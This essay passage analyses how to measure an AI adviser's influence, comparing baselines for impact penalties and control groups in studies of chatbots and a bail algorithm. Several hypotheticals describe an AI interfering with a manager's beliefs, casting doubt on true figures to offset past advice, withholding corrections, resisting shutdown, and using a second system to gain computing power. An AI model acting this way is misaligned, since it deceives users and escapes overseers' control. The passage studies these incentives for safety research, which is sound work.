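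The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. If the company behind A sells the same model under two names, there are three interchangeable assistants with 10 points each. Each product then looks less influential, but the company's total rises from 15 to 20 points. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports another objection, that participants who contribute more to a task may end up with more of the blame.

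*Responsibility and blame* defines a simpler measure: an action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the action became decisive. Each assistant gets one-half, because it would become decisive if the other were removed, and the finance director gets 1. The degrees don't add up to a fixed total, so they are unsuitable for dividing up a measured effect, but they are much easier to work out.

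Courts often don't divide responsibility. *Responsibility and blame* cites the legal principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from either wrongdoer. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame, notes that this doctrine may treat each sufficiently responsible party as fully to blame.

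The legal approach is safer than the simple test or equal shares for a rule against gaining computing power through others. Under the simple test, two assistants could both persuade managers to approve, and each would be excused because of the other. Equal shares would credit each of ten identical assistants with 3 of the 30 points, which might well fall below the limit for that assistant. A researcher who only wants to know the total effect can ignore the shares and remove all the assistants at once.

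### Copying, coasting and spoiling the alternatives

The more alike AI systems are, the more of their influence a comparison between them conceals. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave more than 70 language models open-ended requests and reported strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long identical passages. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that similarity means little without a suitable reference. The original study had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas passed its similarity threshold because they shared a topic and a format. Even so, pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

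In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models and concluded that they "say similar things in different words". They measured similarity on a scale where 0 means as different as randomly paired answers and 1 means as close as two answers from the same model. Different models scored 0.905 for overall meaning but only 0.341 on one measure of shared wording. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike, but answers from different models did not. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research finding that models' answers on standardized creativity tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do.

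None of this shows that assistants tilt advice in the same direction. But comparing a model with its average rival would have missed the Democratic tilt, relative to American voters, shared by all the models in Aldahoul and colleagues' study.

Training against a typical-system baseline can reward an assistant for copying an error that other assistants share. Suppose every other assistant overstates the benefits of more computing access, so that 60% of managers approve it, while an accurate reply would lead 45% to approve. The accurate reply earns a task reward of 0.90, and a reply that repeats the overstatement earns 0.75. If the penalty is λ times the absolute difference from the average rival's approval rate, the accurate reply scores 0.90 − 0.15λ and the other scores 0.75, so repeating the overstatement scores higher whenever λ is above 1.

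The market can also drift as a whole. If every company is allowed to exceed last year's average by 2 points and all of them do, the average rises by 20 points in ten years without any company failing its test. A web search or a human professional would be a better reference, as long as those sources haven't come to rely on the same assistants.

A one-sided penalty removes the reason to copy errors but gives no reason to do better than the usual source, which can be a low standard. Tappin points out that political advertisements are full of spin and cherry-picked facts, and he thinks people should want chatbots to do better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a similar argument about releasing models, treating the added risk as minimal if a model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

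A company can also pass by making the alternatives worse. Tappin cites data showing that people click through to source websites less often when AI summaries are present. Suppose managers make the right decision 80% of the time after a web search and 70% with an assistant. If the source websites lose income and publish less, the figure for search might fall to 65%. The assistant then looks 5 points better than search, although its users decide no better than before and everyone who still searches decides worse. A company that owns both a search engine and an assistant could cause this directly.

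The developer can remove this gain with a whole-history baseline, which estimates how good the alternatives would have been if the assistant had never existed. Damage to the websites then doesn't lower the baseline. But the estimate becomes more speculative every year, because it has to include articles that were never written. A company can at least record which sources its future users consult and how often those sources lead them to the right decision, but it has to do this before launch.

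## One reply, a conversation or a whole deployment

A baseline also needs to specify when the AI's absence begins. "Without the AI" can mean without its latest reply, or without the system since the day the company installed it. These can be very different situations for a manager who has consulted the AI for months.

Research on robots' side effects distinguishes three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the situation when the AI began to act. The whole-history baseline is what would have happened if the AI had never acted, and the single-step baseline is what would have happened if it had skipped only its latest act. Krakovna and colleagues favoured the single-step baseline in 2018 but recommended the whole-history baseline two years later, partly because of an example about a door.

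In the example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The table shows what each baseline contains in this case and in three earlier ones. In the last three columns, the agent has already acted, by saving the vase, opening the door or accelerating the car.

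| Baseline | Sushi on a belt | Vase on a belt | Front door | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Dish uneaten | Vase intact, on the belt | Door shut, vase intact | Car at rest, pedestrian safe |
| Whole history | Diner has eaten it | Vase broken | Door shut, vase intact | Car at rest, pedestrian safe |
| Single step | Diner has eaten it | Vase intact, off the belt | Door open, vase broken | Car hits the pedestrian |

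A starting-state penalty rewards taking the diner's food, a whole-history penalty rewards putting the vase back on the belt, and a single-step penalty gives no reason to shut the door or brake.

### Six months with one adviser

Suppose a manager approves 30% of requests for more computing access in January, when she starts consulting an AI every week. In spring the price of computing capacity falls, so by June she would approve 45% even if she had never used the AI. She has also picked up the AI's way of judging requests, and would approve 55% in June if the AI failed to answer. With its replies, she approves 58%.

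| Baseline in June | Approval under the baseline | Effect, in points | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state: her judgement in January | 30% | +28 | 1.17 |
| Whole history: no AI since January | 45% | +13 | 0.52 |
| Single step: no reply this time | 55% | +3 | 0.12 |

The AI's replies stay within a limit of 0.5 in log-odds only when measured against the single-step baseline. The starting-state figure counts the effect of the fall in prices as the AI's influence, and the single-step figure leaves out everything the AI taught her before June.

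### Keeping a mind as it was

An absolute penalty with a starting-state baseline is lowest when the manager still approves 30%. The price fall alone would raise that to 45%, so the AI can reduce its penalty by 0.15λ if it keeps the new price list from her or casts doubt on the colleague who mentions it. Researchers call this interference, meaning that an agent departs from the default for a purpose other than its task.

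Krakovna and colleagues turned the idea into a test that removes the task reward, so that only the penalty affects the agent's score. If any policy then scores better than the default, such as doing nothing, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere.

They ran a related experiment in the sushi restaurant. One agent got extra reward for keeping as many future tasks possible as it could. Eating the sushi rules out any later task that involves it, so the agent took the dish off the belt in every episode. A second agent got credit only for tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing from the start, and it never interfered. With rewards estimated by a neural network rather than calculated exactly, the first agent averaged 0.64 interferences per episode and the second averaged 0.05.

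An adviser with a starting-state penalty fails the test because, even if the manager asks it nothing, it scores better by writing to her whenever she is about to change her mind. The argument is stronger for advice than for sushi because people revise their views all the time in response to what others tell them. The adviser would therefore have a constant incentive to interfere, and it can do so through its ordinary advice.

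The starting state does have the practical advantage that someone can record it. In January, the company can ask the manager how she would decide a set of sample requests, but in June it can't ask a version of her who never had an AI. The starting state is also a suitable target when the person has asked for it, such as a manager who wants help keeping to her January budget.

### Undoing good advice

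A whole-history baseline removes the AI's reason to interfere with other influences on the manager, such as price changes and colleagues' arguments, because the baseline includes them. But it can reward offsetting. Suppose the AI correctly pointed out in February that use of the company's computers had doubled, and earned its reward for a useful answer. In June the manager's approval rate is still 13 points higher than it would have been without the AI. If the penalty applies every month, the AI can lower it by making her doubt the figure.

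The vase on the belt has the same structure, but undoing advice is worse in two ways. A robot can restore the earlier situation exactly by putting the vase back, but an adviser can't restore an earlier state of mind. It can only persuade the manager again, this time of something false, and she will remember both conversations. Other people may also have acted on the advice. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) supports some short-term offsetting, like closing a door after going through it, but warns that reversing old changes may do severe harm because people have since made decisions based on them. If the manager hired two engineers in April to run the new machines, talking her out of the machines in June leaves the engineers without work.

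The whole-history baseline also gets harder to estimate every month, because by June it includes half a year of conversations the manager would have had without an AI. Krakovna described one difficulty on AXRP, an interview podcast about AI safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and eat the sushi. If the person would have come, the agent should leave the dish alone, and if not, the agent should not destroy it. The baseline therefore has to be the particular course events would have taken, since an average over possible courses wouldn't show which case applies. In a simulation, researchers can replay the same random events without the agent, but Krakovna said it was unclear how this would work in the real world. For the manager, the random event might be whether a colleague with a 10% chance of convincing her would have done so without the AI.

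Small differences can also grow. Lindner and colleagues point out that when any action changes a lot in the environment, nearly everything the agent does looks like a large impact. One remark in February can change whom the manager has lunch with and which project she joins. By June, her history with the remark may differ from her history without it for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Naiff and Goel suggest counting only effects that the agent could have predicted. This is a sensible limit for advice, though it would also excuse an adviser that predicts badly.

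Even the "start" can be hard to place. Lindner and colleagues note that if an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from the start means crashing. Similarly, if an AI that replaced a human adviser halfway through a project had done nothing, the project would have been left without an adviser.

### Leaving the past out

The single-step baseline is what the manager would do now without this reply, which makes it the easiest to estimate for a conversation. It removes the AI's reason to offset its earlier effects, because whatever the AI has already achieved becomes part of the next baseline. For the same reason, it ignores dependence that has already built up.

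A study of doctors who used AI to find growths during bowel examinations illustrates the difference. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards.

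The AI added 7.6 points compared with the period before it, which is a starting-state baseline, and 3.2 points compared with the same doctors once it was gone, which is close to a single-step baseline. A whole-history baseline would require similar doctors who never had the AI, and the trial had none. The average gap between the first and last periods was about 17 months, long enough for doctors to improve by practice alone. Part of the change also reflects who was examined and by whom, since three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods, and no loss of skill.

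Another study did find a loss. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

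Suppose the loss is real, and that these doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations when the AI was on. Detection would then be no better than before the AI was introduced. A single-step comparison, which switches the AI off today, would show a six-point gain from the AI, but that gain would only make up for the loss of skill it had caused.

A penalty based on this comparison favours lasting influence over passing influence. Suppose each of an AI's 26 weekly replies raises a manager's approval rate by 10 points for that week. The penalty is 0.1λ each time, or 2.6λ in total. If the AI instead teaches her a rule of thumb in the first week that has the same effect without further advice, the total penalty is 0.1λ, because from then on she would approve as often even if the AI said nothing.

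### Effects that arrive late

In its simplest form, the single-step baseline also misses effects that take time to appear. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent predicts two futures, one after its action and one after doing nothing, assuming that it stays idle from then on in both. It is then penalized for the difference between them.

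The result depends on how far ahead the comparison looks. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an earlier method by Turner and others compares the two futures at a single later moment, so it misses anything that happens after that. Their own method compares all later moments, with less weight on distant ones. An adviser that persuades a manager in January to cancel her contract with an outside consultant might do no visible harm until May, when a request arrives that only the consultant would have understood. A one-week rollout would miss this harm, and a longer one would catch it only if the AI could predict the request. In the rule-of-thumb example, an accurate rollout over all 26 weeks would remove most of the advantage of teaching the rule.

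Rollouts do not solve the door case. When the agent opens the door, the rollout correctly predicts that the vase will break, and the agent receives a penalty. But once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so shutting the door does not reduce the penalty and may even add to it as a departure from the default.

For an adviser, the equivalent of shutting the door is correcting its own mistakes. Suppose the AI gives the manager a provisional cost estimate so that a meeting can go ahead. The estimate is too low, and 60% of managers in her position would approve based on it, against 40% with the right figure or with no AI. When the AI learns the right figure, a single-step penalty is 0.2λ if it sends the correction and zero if it keeps quiet. Under a whole-history penalty these values are reversed, because the correction returns approval to 40%. This is a serious objection to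 single-step baselines for any system that people consult repeatedly.

### Krakovna's trade-off

Krakovna set out the problem in the 2020 post she wrote as Vika. A baseline that gives no reason to offset also gives no reason to undo delayed effects, since undoing them is a form of offsetting. Whether offsetting is good depends on the task. The agent should close a door it opened only to reach the store, but it should not undo saving the vase, which was the purpose of the task. The starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off but brings back interference.

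Her main proposal is to use the whole-history baseline and prevent bad offsetting with a task reward that the robot receives for as long as the vase is intact.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage in those states. Some tasks have no clear end at which the reward could start. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

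All three apply to advice, and the last two apply more strongly than they do to robots. A conversation that lasts for months has no point where the task is complete. If the AI earns a reward for every month in which the manager believes the right usage figure, it also has a reason to remain her adviser and to protect that belief against other sources, even after the figure is out of date. The fix for offsetting then reintroduces interference.

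Krakovna also proposed restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the robot saves the vase, the new baseline begins with the vase safe, so putting it back would count as a departure. She assumed rewards are rare. If a user rates every reply of a chatbot, the baseline restarts after every reply, and the method becomes the single-step baseline it was meant to improve. If the manager instead gives one rating at the end of each month, the AI has a reason to correct a wrong estimate within the month but none to reverse advice from February. Naiff and Goel consider a similar method a possible middle ground, in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares its actions with having done nothing since the start of that period.

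A whole-history baseline depends on how much time has passed, which makes it awkward for standard training methods. As a third repair, she suggested comparing the agent's whole policy with inaction once, at the start. For an AI adviser, this would mean judging its complete rule for answering before it has any conversations. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to install the adviser, but it doesn't help the AI choose its next reply.

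Means are harder to distinguish from purpose when an AI affects people than when it affects vases. If the manager learns to check usage data herself because the AI keeps mentioning it, that could be an unintended side effect or the best result of six months' advice. Krakovna told AXRP that even for agents that build things, the good consequences of a finished task are hard to specify and to separate from side effects. She called restarting the baseline "a bit hacky" and said she did not know the right choice.

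### Paying to have fewer options

Stuart Armstrong commented on Vika's post that the single-step penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give something up now to restrict its own later choices. An ordinary reward-maximizer would not, because it can leave an option unused. Others can exploit a time-inconsistent agent by demanding something in exchange for restrictions that lower its reward and don't benefit them.

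The inconsistency arises when a penalty measures what the agent could do, as many penalties for gaining power are meant to. Suppose the rule against gaining computing power penalizes only increases in the share of requests that an AI could get approved if it tried. Next week the AI has to explain the company's usage figures, which will impress the managers and raise the share from 50% to 70%. With λ = 1, the penalty for this is 0.2. If the AI first arranges that managers never consult it about approvals, the share falls to zero and the explanation can't raise it. The AI would therefore give up as much as 0.2 in task reward to lose its say over approvals.

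A starting-state or whole-history baseline does not help, because the penalty still depends on the AI's own options. The AI could lose its say and still influence approvals through the loophole that Armstrong described for subagents, by having a second system with the same leanings advise on them. Its loss of say is therefore less welcome than it might seem in a system that should not seek power.

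The argument does not carry over directly to an influence penalty, which depends on what people decide, not on what the AI could make them decide. An AI under this penalty gains nothing merely from having fewer options, but it can still gain by changing the situation it will face later. For example, it could teach a manager a habit so that its later replies incur no penalty.

### One threshold for an answer, another for the deployment

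The safety rule that Bengio and colleagues propose uses both a short comparison and a long one. The limit α on the added risk of a single answer rests on a single-step comparison. A separate limit, A_safe, applies to the whole deployment:

logit P(H | guarded system) − logit P(H | constant abstention) ≤ A_safe,

where H is the harmful event and the guarded system is the one that withholds answers above α. The system estimates the risk of a single answer itself. The risk of the deployment is defined by the probabilities that an ideally trained predictor would give, so it serves as a standard for judging the system and not as a check that runs while it answers.

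A system can stay within α on every answer and still exceed A_safe, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the harmful event has a 1% chance under constant abstention, and each of 100 answers raises its log-odds by 0.04. With α at 0.5, the guardrail releases all of them. If the increases add up, the total is 4 and the risk rises to about 35%. Each answer could add only 0.005 if the total had to stay within 0.5.

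But the increases need not sum to the total effect. A developer would have to establish how the effects of single answers combine before dividing the permitted total among them. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether each answer should get a fixed share, or whether the system should keep a running account or restart the account after each episode. If a manager consults an AI adviser for months, restarting after every conversation would again leave out the influence built up in earlier ones.

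Constant abstention is a whole-history baseline with a system that is present but never answers. A manager would soon stop consulting such a system, so an estimate for the rest of the year has to account for whomever she would ask instead. The comparison also lets answers that make the harmful event less likely offset others that make it more likely, so the total can stay within the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the designers define the event. If the definition covers harm to any user, helping some people would make up for harming others.

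### A reply to one person and a policy for millions

Some harms arise only from many replies combined. One event Bengio and colleagues consider is a concentration of resources in a single actor, which many plausible-looking answers could cause together.

Suppose a million managers each ask the same AI about one request for extra capacity from its developer, and decide independently. If the AI always abstains, 2% approve, or about 20,000. If it answers, 3% approve, or about 30,000. The harmful event is more than 25,000 approvals, which almost never happens under constant abstention and almost always happens when the AI answers. Yet replacing any one answer with an abstention lowers the expected total by a hundredth of an approval, so the event remains almost certain. By the single-answer test, each answer has practically no effect on the event, so α blocks none of them, although together they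 cause it.

Bengio and colleagues expect that large harms would need many coordinated errors. They illustrate this with a mental-health chatbot that has 100 risky turns with each of 100 users and a 1% chance of misjudging any one turn in the dangerous direction. If the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Their proof does not assume independence, which would be a poor assumption for a widely used system, since one wrong judgement about a common kind of message can recur with every user who sends it.

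People also pass on what an AI tells them. Suppose a manager with no contact with the AI, direct or indirect, approves 30% of requests. Reading its reply adds 20 points, and hearing about it from colleagues adds up to another 20, in proportion to how many of them have read it. A company gives the AI to a random half of its managers as an experiment. Those with it approve 30 + 20 + 10 = 60%, and those without it approve 30 + 10 = 40%, so the measured effect is 20 points. If the company then gives everyone the AI, approval rises to 70%, 40 points more than with no AI. The experiment missed half of this effect because hearing about the reply from colleagues raised approval equally in both groups.

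Statisticians also call this interference, in a different sense from the robot and sushi example. The usual remedy is to randomly assign whole groups, such as giving the AI to some offices and not others. That works if managers rarely talk to colleagues in other offices. It works less well for an assistant that the general public uses, because people with and without it work for the same employers and vote in the same elections.

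## What experiments with different control groups found

Random assignment makes two groups of people alike on average, but researchers still have to decide what the control group should do while the other group uses an AI. Its members might sit quietly, wait their turn for the same AI, text a stranger or talk to a different AI, and whatever they do becomes the baseline. Even a control group that receives no treatment experiences something, such as fifteen minutes alone or the knowledge that other people are receiving help.

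Many trials measure people both before and after. The researchers can then calculate

effect = (change in the group with the AI) − (change in the control group).

Without the second term, the baseline is the starting state.

### A flattering chatbot and a critical one

Tappin objected that the humans in the study of flattering chatbots, who affirmed users' actions less often than AI did, were mostly strangers. The choice of prompts also affects that comparison. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the writer's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The models sided with the writer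 in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0% because the researchers picked only posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer. The third set was 6,560 statements mentioning harmful or irresponsible acts, of which the models endorsed 47%. The figures of 48, 51 and 47 average about 49, so the headline number seems to be a gap in percentage points.

The endorsement rate also leaves out replies that neither clearly affirm nor reject what the user did. For the general requests, only 885 of a typical model's replies counted. The study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that other ways of counting give the same pattern.

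Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had condemned them, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Afterwards, people rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the differences and percentage increases in the paper.

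| Experiment | After a critical reply | After a flattering reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, 804 people | 3.3 | 5.3 | +2.0 |
| Imagined conflict, 801 people | 3.6 | 5.1 | +1.5 |
| Own conflict, 800 people | 4.2 | 5.2 | +1.0 |

The flattered groups' final ratings were almost the same in each experiment. The measured effect varied by a factor of two mainly because the critical replies lowered people's ratings more in some experiments than in others.

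None of the experiments had a group that talked to no AI, so they can't show how much of each difference came from the flattery. In the live chat, the flattery caused all of the one-point gap if people would have rated themselves 4.2 unaided, but the criticism caused all of it if they would have rated themselves 5.2. The criticism was also different in the live chat. In the imagined quarrels, the critical reply matched what most people on the forum thought. In the live chat, the critical model condemned everybody, even though nobody had judged the participants' conflicts and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones.

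Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is evidence that a reply written to take no side can still influence someone who is asking for a verdict.

The design measures how a developer's choice between two ways of replying affects users. After flattering replies, people were 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of the letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies and 50% after flattering ones. These results give a developer choosing between the two chatbots good reason to worry about the flattering one, but they are much less useful to a parent wondering whether a teenager would be better off without any chatbot.

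### Waiting for treatment

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth built to treat mental illness. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. For four weeks, one group used the chatbot and the other was on a waiting list for it.

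Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among chatbot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of eating disorders. These percentages compare users with their own condition at the start of the trial. People tend to sign up for a trial when they feel especially bad, and some would have felt better a month later anyway. The waiting-list group is there to account for that recovery, so the trial's estimate of the chatbot's effect is the difference between the groups, not the 51%.

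Tappin reports criticism of using waiting lists as control groups, based on research suggesting that being on a list may itself make symptoms worse. Someone who expects treatment soon may put off looking for other help, and waiting for help is stressful.

Suppose depression scores average 20 at the start and 10 after four weeks with the chatbot, a fall of 50%. If people on the waiting list fall to 16, the measured effect is 6 points. If the same people would have fallen to 14 had nobody told them about a list, the effect against ordinary life is 4 points. If a human therapist would have brought them down to 9, the chatbot is 1 point worse than therapy. (All these scores are invented.)

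Tappin defends the waiting list as a realistic baseline for some potential users of such a chatbot, because therapists are scarce and these people really would wait for months. But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so it can't support the comparison with human therapy that Tappin found in the university's publicity and the press coverage.

### A stranger, a video or nobody

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot built on GPT-3 with three control groups. Online workers spent 15 minutes talking to the chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The researchers measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The last column subtracts each control group's change from the chatbot group's, so a negative number means the chatbot reduced loneliness more than that control did.

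| Group | People | Before | After | Change | Chatbot's effect against this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.8 | – |
| Another person | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.1 | +0.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.1 | −3.7 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.9 | −11.7 |

The chatbot appeared to reduce loneliness much more than doing nothing, somewhat more than watching YouTube, and no more than talking with a stranger. Much of its 11.7-point advantage over doing nothing comes from the control group, whose loneliness rose by 4.9 points after the researchers told them to spend 15 minutes without using a device or interacting with any person or pet. Few people choose to spend 15 minutes that way, so this comparison makes the chatbot look better than a comparison with an ordinary evening at home would.

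De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did more than YouTube, but their tests compare each group with its own starting point. The fall was significant in the chatbot group and just missed significance in the YouTube group, which doesn't establish a difference between the two. Calculated from the reported test results, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.7-point gap runs from about 8 points in the chatbot's favour to 1 point in YouTube's. The finding that the chatbot was "on par" with a person is just as uncertain, since the data are consistent with the chatbot being anywhere from 6 points better than a stranger to 7 points worse. Only the comparison with doing nothing gives a clear result.

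The experiment also had a group that talked to the chatbot believing it was human, and their loneliness fell by 9.9 points. The difference might show that the belief helps, but the group was not a random sample. Only 37% of the people given the disguised chatbot were fooled, and the researchers dropped the rest, leaving 32 people who had started out lonelier than the others, at 42.70. The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly on one confusing question, though they found the same pattern with those people included.

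A longer trial gave a different ranking. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, assigned first-year university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive chatbot, or write a one-sentence journal entry. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that, of the 296 students, only those who texted another student were less lonely on day 15. The chatbot was no better than the journal at easing loneliness, although it expressed more empathy than the human partners did.

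Tappin describes an experiment from the published version of De Freitas and colleagues' work in which a chatbot did reduce loneliness compared with a journaling exercise. This need not conflict with Li and colleagues' result, because De Freitas and colleagues' single-session experiments measured loneliness right after the session, while Li and colleagues measured it after two weeks. Li and colleagues also found a short-term benefit. Sam's users reported less negative mood after their chats than the students who kept a journal, but this did not lead to less loneliness.

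The human partners also differ. Contact with an anonymous online worker ends with the session, but a fellow first-year student can become a friend, and the students who had texted a peer were the most likely to keep texting after the study. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, notes that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might help someone more isolated, such as an elderly person. For someone with nobody to text, a control group that texts a peer doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

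### Search engines, articles and advertisements

The baseline matters in the same way when people use chatbots to learn facts. Tappin describes two experiments in which people answered questions about American crime rates and vaccine safety after using ChatGPT, searching the internet or doing neither. Those who used ChatGPT had more accurate beliefs than those who did neither, but the researchers did not detect a difference in accuracy between ChatGPT users and those who searched. A later British study with more topics and newer chatbots found the same pattern.

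Chatbots did less well when compared with experts. Tappin cites a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots with material from bodies such as the World Health Organization. In some experiments, people who used the chatbot ended up with beliefs at least as accurate as those of the comparison group, and in others their beliefs were less accurate. In a separate study, ChatGPT's fact-checks were less helpful for telling true headlines from false ones than fact-checks that researchers had written according to best practice.

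Most of these experiments used models that are now years old. Chatbots have since improved and can search the web themselves, so a trial today that compared a chatbot with a search engine would largely compare two ways of reading the same web pages. Tappin knew of no such trial with the most advanced models.

For deliberate persuasion, Tappin reports a consistently large effect when the control group sees no message, a smaller one when it reads a persuasive text, and mixed results when it watches a video advertisement. These comparisons measure different things. Suppose 40% of people support a policy after no message, 46% after reading the chatbot's arguments as an article, and 50% after a conversation with it. Compared with no message, the chatbot's effect is 10 points, of which 6 come from arguments that could have been printed and 4 from the conversation itself. A regulator worried about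 chatbots in particular would need the 4-point figure, while one worried about how many votes a campaign could gain from a tool it would otherwise not have used would need the 10-point figure.

The comparison can also be another chatbot that gives the same advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and real market data supported several different rankings. For half of the participants, the AI adapted its arguments to their values and personal circumstances, while the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

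With the generic arguments, 35.0% of people reconsidered their ranking. With the tailored ones, 59.2% did, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). The 24-point difference measures the effect of tailoring, but the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the advice as a whole, because nobody ranked the stocks twice without talking to an AI. If, for example, 20% of people would have reconsidered without the AI, the generic advice accounted for 15 points and the tailored advice for 39.

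Rahman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which political messages tailored to a reader's profile did no better than untargeted ones. They also cite short online debates in which an AI that knew some facts about its opponents won them over more often than human debaters did. These findings don't contradict each other, because the political studies compared tailored messages with generic ones, while the debates compared the AI with humans.

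### Agreement without influence

Counting how often people follow an AI's advice can be a misleading way to measure its influence, as an experiment in a Wisconsin court shows. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to demand a cash deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk from their age and nine facts about their criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers ran the algorithm on every case but showed the judge the recommendation only in a randomly chosen subset.

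| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge set cash bail where the algorithm recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge set cash bail where the algorithm recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in about three-quarters of the cases where it was visible and 70% of those where it was hidden. Agreement was presumably common even in the hidden cases because the judge and the algorithm were responding to the same criminal records. The algorithm's influence on agreement is the difference between the two rates, estimated in the paper at 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. If seeing the recommendation never made the judge disagree with it, it explains about 7% of the agreements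 in the visible cases and changed the outcome in about 19% of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed.

The rest of the table shows how the overall bail rate can hide the algorithm's influence. The share of people who had to pay bail was almost the same in both groups, but the algorithm seems to have pushed the judge in both directions. The judge set bail 8 percentage points more often where it recommended bail, and 3 points less often where it recommended release. These shifts almost cancelled out because the algorithm recommended release in nearly two-thirds of cases.

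Although the recommendations influenced the judge's decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that they left the judge's error rate unchanged. One such error is setting bail for someone who would have returned to court anyway. Nobody can observe this error directly, because the person did not get the chance to be released without paying. The researchers used random assignment to measure changes in it indirectly. When someone would behave well if released, the judge either correctly releases them or needlessly sets bail. Because chance decided who was in which group, the shares of correct releases and needless bail add up to the same total in both groups. So if the share of correct releases, which the court can observe, rises by 2 points, the share of needless bail must have fallen by 2 points.

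Imai (2025), in a talk also called *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, concluded that only the algorithm's extreme recommendations were useful. Results in other courts seem similar. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed research on such tools and found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

The experiment may slightly understate the influence because it randomized cases rather than judges. A judge could have learned patterns in the algorithm's recommendations from the cases where they were visible and applied them in the control cases, which would have raised agreement there. The same kind of leakage occurs when managers with an AI talk to colleagues without one.

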